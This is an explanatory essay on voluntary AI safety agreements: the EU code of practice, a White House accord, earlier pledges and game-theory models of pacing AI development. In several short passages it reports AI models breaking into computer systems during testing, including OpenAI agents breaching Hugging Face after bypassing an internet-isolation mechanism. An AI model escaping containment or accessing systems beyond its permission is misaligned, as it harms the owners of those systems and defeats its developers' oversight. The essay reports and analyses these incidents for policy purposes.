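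## The EU code of practice and the White House accord

AI developers have also signed two agreements that, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's, are public. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Both are voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law behind it, whereas refusing to sign the accord has few consequences beyond a loss of standing.

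### What the code's signatories promise

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each must document its model, inform the firms that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Releasing such a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

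Independent experts wrote the code to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it does not exempt a company from the Act, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter writes down how it will manage severe risks and how much risk it will accept. It checks its models for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It normally has to use outside evaluators as well as run its own tests. It also gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model and must file an initial report on any serious incident within 2 to 15 days,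 depending on the harm.

One commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four jobs that a signatory must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The Commission focuses on this division because it sees the greatest need for clarification there, more than a year after the code appeared.

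Signatories to the code send their reports to the AI Office, and their rivals see a summary at most, so the code doesn't create a shared pool of tests. Other developers therefore benefit mainly from a lower risk of accidents, which they enjoy whether or not they sign.

### Who stayed out

The Commission's first published list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on it. Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

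Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted it would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules overreach.

Google had similar worries but signed anyway. It warned that the code could slow the approval of models, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law. Meta and Google may therefore have made different decisions because they weighed the benefits and drawbacks of signing differently, rather than because only Google liked the code.

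### What signing saves

A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain any gaps. It has also warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. It mainly checks whether signatories are following the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

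An example with invented numbers shows how two companies could decide differently about signing the code. Suppose the Act's duties cost each developer 10, and proving compliance costs 1 through the code or 4 by some other route. The code also contains measures that both developers think the Act doesn't require. If these extra measures cost the first developer 2, signing costs it 13 in total and refusing costs 14, so it signs. If they cost the second developer 5, signing costs it 16, so it refuses. xAI could have made the same calculation for each chapter separately.

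The developer spends 10 on what the law requires whether or not it signs the code. In the open evaluation pool, a developer that stayed out saved the whole cost of its suite and used everyone else's. A developer that refuses to sign the code saves only the cost of the extra measures, so it can free-ride much less. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing, and the developer would sign only if it expected to gain at least 13 in some other way.

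A company can avoid the Act itself only by keeping its models out of the EU. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. Losing a large market is a heavy penalty, comparable to the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, but European customers also lose access to the model.

### After enforcement began

In the example, a developer loses 14 by refusing only if it expects the Commission to enforce the Act. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Early signatories therefore got some leniency, but that benefit has ended.

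The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $200 billion could owe up to $6 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so the fine doesn't yet apply to every model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he recalls that the office had been very cooperative until then. It now expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, so the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

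Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 instead reports that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about safety and security, and that some of the companies were Chinese.

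The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety questions, so outsiders can't compare its treatment of signatories and non-signatories. Most Western developers of the most advanced models have signed, so some signatories probably received the questions. If so, signing didn't spare them scrutiny, though it may have made the questions easier to answer. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code.

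The Commission can request information without having found a violation. False or incomplete answers can lead to fines, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a company skipped a test can now report it to an authority that can punish the company.

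### Six signatures at the White House

The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems during testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Trump opposed new safety rules and said AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories committed to four layers of control:

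1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
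4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open whether governments should eventually turn these steps into law.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. It is unclear why. Developers based outside the United States, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, also did not sign.

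The table compares the accord with the EU code and with an earlier set of White House pledges from 2023.

| Developer | White House pledges (2023) | EU code (August 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
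| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Meta refused to sign the EU code, a detailed text that a regulator uses to judge compliance, but later signed the White House accord, a short text that no regulator oversees. Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. The simpler explanation for these choices is that Meta prefers commitments it can interpret for itself, though it may instead have changed its mind about safety commitments after the incidents of 2026.

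### An auditor by the end of the year

The accord contains no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump described it as "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

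Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this leaves a large gap because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to risks it already handles well. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A signatory with a weak audit is like the developer that joined the evaluation pool and contributed an empty suite.

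Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. The same six companies took part, so the accord had apparently gained no signatories in two months.

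These dates make the accord somewhat stronger, because if a company has to name its auditor by a set date, anyone can see whether it has missed the deadline. They don't settle what the auditor may examine, whether its findings will be public or what happens if a company ignores them.

### What a company loses by refusing

A company's reservation payoff depends on the rules that apply to it anyway.

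| | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that still bind a non-signatory | The AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue | No new federal rules, but state laws still apply |
| Main benefit of signing | An easier way to prove compliance | Good standing with the administration and a say in standards |
| Main cost of signing | Any measures that go beyond the Act | An audit, a board committee and a public promise |
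| Who checks | The AI Office | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board |

Good standing with the president could still be valuable to a developer, because the federal government buys AI systems, controls exports and could write future rules. But Microsoft and Amazon evidently thought they could go without signing, and there is no public sign that the administration has punished them.

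Refusing to sign also has a small legal advantage. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out takes a legal risk that it would have avoided by making no promise. This risk could make the accord more enforceable than it looks, but it also gives cautious companies a reason not to sign.

State laws reduce the advantage of refusing to sign the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points to state requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and to safety audits in Illinois. California has also created a process for validating AI auditors. A developer that must pay for an audit under state law gives up little by promising one in the accord.

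The accord could also affect non-signatories through Congress. If legislators conclude from it that the industry can police itself, Microsoft and Amazon will avoid federal regulation without having promised anything. They would be free-riding on the signatories' promises, although the public might have been better off with the regulation. If Congress instead turns the accord into law, non-signatories will have to follow standards that their competitors helped write. A company that expects such a law has more reason to sign now.

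### When almost everyone signs

Environmental treaties showed that an agreement can have many members who promised only what they would have done anyway. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had also signed the code's safety chapter, which already covers risk oversight, internal checks and outside evaluation.

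Much of the EU code also drew on existing practice. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a late draft with documents from more than a dozen companies. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. But these passages don't prove that those companies follow the practices, or that every company has adopted them.

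A promise to continue an existing practice can still be useful. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to shorten its tests, and a public commitment makes that more embarrassing. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe which safety practices companies would have dropped without the commitment.

Existing controls can also fail. Deutscher notes that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. An accord that gets companies to test their controls properly could help even if every signatory already has them.

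### How companies scored on earlier pledges

The accord followed earlier voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which seven companies made in July 2023 and eight more made that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them against insiders and hackers, label AI-generated content and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). At the time, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the first seven might already be following most of the guidelines.

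Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score each company on the eight commitments, based on public evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

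These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because details could help an attacker. But a company has little reason to keep a promise that outsiders can't check. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed.

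In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks, and would do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered a risk intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. More companies joined later.

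*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

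The standard was demanding, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company kept only 35% of its Seoul promise. But the lowest-scoring areas included limits that could force a company to stop, which would be the most expensive part of the promise to keep and would cost much more than publishing a framework. This is what one would expect if companies sign to protect their reputation and then fulfil the commitments that don't interfere with their products.

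A company that falls short can expect public criticism but little else. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement. Under the EU code, the AI Office can demand the documents and decide whether the company has complied.

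### Whether outsiders gain or lose

Some critics argue that safety commitments protect large companies from competition. An audit that costs 2 takes 0.2% of revenue from a developer with sales of 1,000, but 10% from a developer with sales of 20. Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller firms, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. Developers of open models also object that they can't monitor copies that other people run on their own computers.

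David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. A year later, Sacks praised the accord's signatories for "accepting responsibility". He evidently objects more to binding rules than to large companies making joint safety promises.

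In terms of Segal's model, the dispute is about whether the externality on non-signatories is positive or negative. Suppose the accord leads large customers to avoid developers without an external audit. A small developer would lose 3 in sales without an audit, so it pays 2 for one. If the accord also prevents accidents that would have cost this developer 1, the accord leaves it 1 worse off overall, but if those accidents would have cost it 3, it is 1 better off.

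Critics emphasise the audit and the lost sales, while signatories emphasise trust and avoided accidents. Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. That confidence could help companies that didn't sign by making customers more willing to use AI in general, or hurt them by drawing customers to the six signatories.

The two agreements may affect smaller developers differently. The EU code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most small companies don't have to follow it. Several small European firms signed the code, but they may have done so because they found the lighter chapters useful, so their signatures are little evidence of how burdensome the safety duties are. Meta and Nvidia both release open models and signed the accord, so they evidently don't expect it to harm them. Smaller developers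 of open models may be less confident, since they don't take part in the signatories' meetings.

Cheaper audits would help resolve the dispute. If the small developer in the example could get an adequate audit for 0.5, it would gain from the accord in both cases. The signatories could publish their audit methods for smaller companies to reuse, which would reduce the cost without lowering the standard. They could also disclose what their first audits cost, so that outsiders could judge the burden on a company a hundredth of the signatories' size.

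## Agreements to slow AI development

The White House accord commits companies to audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop their models. Some leaders of these companies have called for such limits because they fear that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. An agreement to slow down is harder to sustain than one to share tests or hire auditors, because companies that stay out benefit from the lower risk and also take customers and a technical lead from those that slow down.

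### What an outsider gains from a slowdown

The four developers from the evaluation example illustrate the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose a slowdown by one, two, three or four developers is worth 10, 16, 20 or 22 to each of the four, as the test suites were. A developer that slows down loses 11, but 6 of that is now business that moves to the developers that keep going, which share it equally. If all four slow down, no business moves, so each loses only 5.

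| Developers that slow down | Payoff of each one that slows | Payoff of each one that doesn't | Payoff of a non-contributor in the evaluation pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 38 | 20 |
| 4 | 17 | – | – |

A developer that expects the other three to slow down gets 38 by racing ahead and 17 by joining them. It would want a payment of at least 21 to join, compared with 9 in the evaluation pool. A complete agreement is worth more to the developers than a full pool was, but staying out is also much more tempting.

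These figures assume that each slowdown reduces the danger a little. If the danger depends only on the most advanced model anyone has built, three developers gain no safety by slowing down while the fourth races. Each of the three would lose 11, so they would soon speed up again, and the fourth would end up with 0 instead of 38. Like the pact that lapses unless everyone signs, this gives the fourth developer a reason to join. The threat to speed up again is also believable, because the other three gain nothing by slowing down without the fourth.

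### Pledges and proposals in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is easy to defend if the danger depends only on the most advanced model, since a company that isn't ahead can't reduce that danger by stopping alone. But if several companies are level and all follow this rule, none of them will pause.

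In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

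The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

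The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. So a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least temporarily, when it has just lost control of its own model. It has much less reason to do so when its rivals would create the danger anyway.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

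1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access to its internal systems, training and safety practices, much like the access employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate their safety standards and the pace of development.
3. Governments eventually reach global agreements.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither company's promise limits how fast it may develop AI.

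Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Delaying an unsafe model protects a company from its own mistakes but doesn't reduce the pressure that its other releases put on competitors.

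By December, Amodei had turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's principles for a law, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. A law would bind companies that refuse to sign voluntary agreements, but only those within the legislature's jurisdiction.

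The four developers that endorsed pacing in September are all American-owned. There is no public sign that a Chinese developer has made a similar commitment, and DeepSeek also stayed out of the EU code and the White House accord. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, which would presumably slow Chinese developers without their consent.

Antitrust law could deter even willing American companies from joining pacing agreements. Holland & Knight point out that an existing law protecting some joint research covers these agreements only in part.

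### When two rivals would both hold back

Companies might not need a contract to slow down if each would do so as long as the other did. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms advance when they race. The threshold represents progress in safety research and in the institutions that manage AI. Disasters cannot happen while both firms stay at or below it. If the more capable firm goes above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Disasters then occur at rate λ, called the hazard.

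Before a disaster, firm i with capability Aᵢ and a rival with capability Aⱼ earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The first effect (α) is larger than the second (β), so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Suppose the two firms start level and exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, meaning that both advance at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth

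1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current annual profit. If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms may lose everything. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down, so pacing is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is at least as large as that lost growth. The discount rate cancels out.

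For example, let α be 0.5 and β be 0.3, so that profits grow by 0.2 for each unit of capability that both firms gain. Let safety advance at half speed. Pacing then lowers the firms' profit growth by 0.1, and it beats racing only if the hazard is at least 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that is a nearly 10% annual chance of disaster.

Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in this example. This is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up all the growth from its own progress while its rival keeps advancing. The outcomes are therefore:

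- If the hazard is below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. Either firm would gain by racing.
- If it is between 0.1 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- If it is above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. A firm that is ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced.

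Public statements matter most when the hazard is in the middle range, where each firm mainly needs to know that the other will slow down. The endorsements of 12 September could help there, but they can't if the hazard is too low, because both firms would want to break the agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on the hazard, but real executives evidently don't. With a discount rate of 0.25, an executive who puts the hazard at 0.05 values racing at 10 times current profit and pacing at 6.7 times. One who puts it at 0.2 values racing at 4 times current profit. These two executives could sincerely disagree about whether an agreement was worth having. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits, so a hazard too low to make them slow down may still be far too high for everyone else.

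A pacing agreement depends on the threat that if either firm departs from it, both will race from then on. In the middle range this threat is believable, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

Even when the hazard is high, firms may keep racing if safety is already far behind. Models above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about two years. An agreement to slow down may therefore fail if companies make it only after a long race.

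Faster safety research makes agreement easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the hazard needed for pacing would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Funding safety research therefore also reduces the losses from waiting for it.

### Progress that rivals can't see

In the setup so far, each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. But AI companies can use a new model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability.

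A firm that breaks the agreement can race until its rival responds. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the lead never disappears.

With a hazard of 0.2 and a delay of L years, cheating is worth

10 − 6e^(−0.1L)

times current profit. It is worth 4 if the rival responds immediately and rises towards 10 as the delay grows. Pacing is worth 6.7, so the firms can sustain it only if the delay is less than about 5.9 years. Lower hazards leave much less room.

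| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which the firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | They can't pace at all |
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.20 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

These limits come from the same invented numbers, so they aren't a guide to how long a company can safely keep an AI model private. They also look generous because, in the paper's model, a hidden capability brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. In reality, a company can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research, and the AI model can cause harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

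Although secret terms increased the number of suites in the pool of overlapping tests, hiding conduct in an agreement to slow AI development only makes cheating more profitable. Both firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay, but only if rivals learn what they find. Amodei suggested organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and Fudenberg and Koh give the same example. An evaluator that reports only to the company it works in might improve that company's safety practices, but competitors would still have to guess how fast the company was going. To protect trade secrets, the evaluator could tell competitors only whether the company had kept to the agreed pace.

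Anthropic and OpenAI both need evaluators. If only Anthropic's progress were visible, OpenAI could check that Anthropic was keeping to a slower pace and then race in secret. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment therefore matters more than a second signature usually would. But access isn't enough, because the companies haven't published a common measure of speed that evaluators could check.

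### When only one company slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a company achieves by slowing down alone. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

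| What the developers do | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

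The developer that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. Its two rivals, in effect non-signatories, slow down somewhat in response but still spend hundreds of times as much of their computing power on capability research as it does.

Gan's calculation also separates the two things an outsider gains. Under the common rule, the developers accept another month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a racing developer requires 8.3 points. Of that 8.3, 0.25 comes from discounting future profits, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two developers, and 7.5 from the prize. On these numbers, the wish to stay ahead is a much bigger obstacle than ordinary free-riding on the lower risk.

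That conclusion depends on how dangerous racing is. The effects of the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so Gan averages two calculations that remove them in opposite orders. The prize then accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% if that chance is 25%. The 75% figure and the length of the takeoff are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrative.

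Gan finds that a voluntary promise to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. The results differ because Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can start racing as soon as they see a rival speed up. Gan's result is therefore the better guide unless companies can see one another's progress, which evaluators could make possible, and can change course quickly.

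In Gan's model, safety research doesn't replace a limit on speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The developers would offset part of the gain by racing faster. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule limiting speed, the chance would be about 4%.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the developers to the coordinated pace, because none of them could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. But foreign developers could read the findings too, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals.

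### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leading country might instead persuade a rival to drop out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to build a transformative AI system. Either state's research may cause accidents that harm both. The leader shares some of its older discoveries, and in return the other state does no research of its own. If either breaks the bargain, they race.

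Stafford and Trager compare this bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. They argue that sharing knowledge can work where payments fail. A state that accepted money and stopped its research would fall further behind each year. Eventually it could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would stop paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the trailing state can still credibly threaten to resume racing.

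Whether the bargain is possible can depend on the size of the gap. In one example, the weaker state prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader is too little threatened to share anything. Both accept the bargain only at a gap of two. When basic AI advances bring smaller benefits, a large gap alone can prevent a race, because the weaker state gives up.

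This approach conflicts with Amodei's proposed limits on chip exports. Such limits could widen the gap between the United States and China until the United States saw no reason to bargain, even if China still found research worth pursuing. The bargain also reduces the number of states doing dangerous research without slowing the leader's own work, so it could prevent accidents but wouldn't give safety research much more time.

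In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) also proposes giving companies a benefit for joining. A matchmaker would arrange for them to share computing power and data, charge a fee for each deal and spend the fees on safety research. It would exclude companies that avoided the fees. But the deals speed up AI development, so the scheme works only if the research it pays for makes AI safer without making it more capable. Kapelko's proof assumes that the research mostly has this effect.

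### Punishing only those who promised

In other models, companies are free to refuse an agreement, but those that sign and cheat are punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs of developers drawn from a larger population. Each developer can work safely or take risks, which is cheaper and faster. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

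If taking risks makes development 1.5 times as fast, safe work is better for the group once the chance of a disaster exceeds 33%. Without an agreement, though, developers choose safe work only when that chance exceeds 78%. Between those figures, developers have an incentive to take risks even though safe work is better for the group.

Before starting work, two developers can both promise to be safe. If one breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never promised is not punished. In simulations, these commitments reduced risky work in the range where incentives conflict, particularly when punishment was otherwise not very effective. Unlike punishing all risky work, they did not discourage innovation when the danger was low.

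Refusing to commit brings little advantage because, in the main version of the model, developers willing to commit take risks themselves when a partner refuses. A disaster also destroys only the profits of the developer that took the risks, so outsiders don't benefit when signatories act safely. The model therefore leaves out the form of free-riding that makes a slowdown so hard to sustain. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers but leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

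### A developer outside the agreement

The four main models treat a refusal very differently.

| Model | Parties | What happens if one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | No agreement remains, and both race |
| Gan | Three developers in one country | The others can still slow down, but refusing brings a better chance of the prize |
| Stafford and Trager | A leading state and a weaker one | No bargain remains, and the states may race |
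| Han and colleagues | Pairs from a larger population | The partner also takes risks, and nobody punishes the refusal |

In a two-firm model, no firm can free-ride on an agreement among the others, because if one refuses, only one is left. Fudenberg and Koh use such a model, so they can show when two rivals could sustain a slowdown but not whether a third developer would join it.

A simple extension of the model suggests how much time two leading companies could gain by slowing down if a third never did. In the model, danger depends only on the most advanced AI system, so a developer that is behind adds none until it catches up. Suppose the third company is one year of full-speed progress behind, and the leaders move at half speed. The third company catches up in two years. After that, the leaders can no longer keep the most advanced system below the safety threshold, however slowly they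 go.

The leaders might not think two years of safety are worth losing their advantage. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leading firm paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A company that cared even slightly about harm to the public might accept such a small loss, but the slowdown would still end when the rival caught up.
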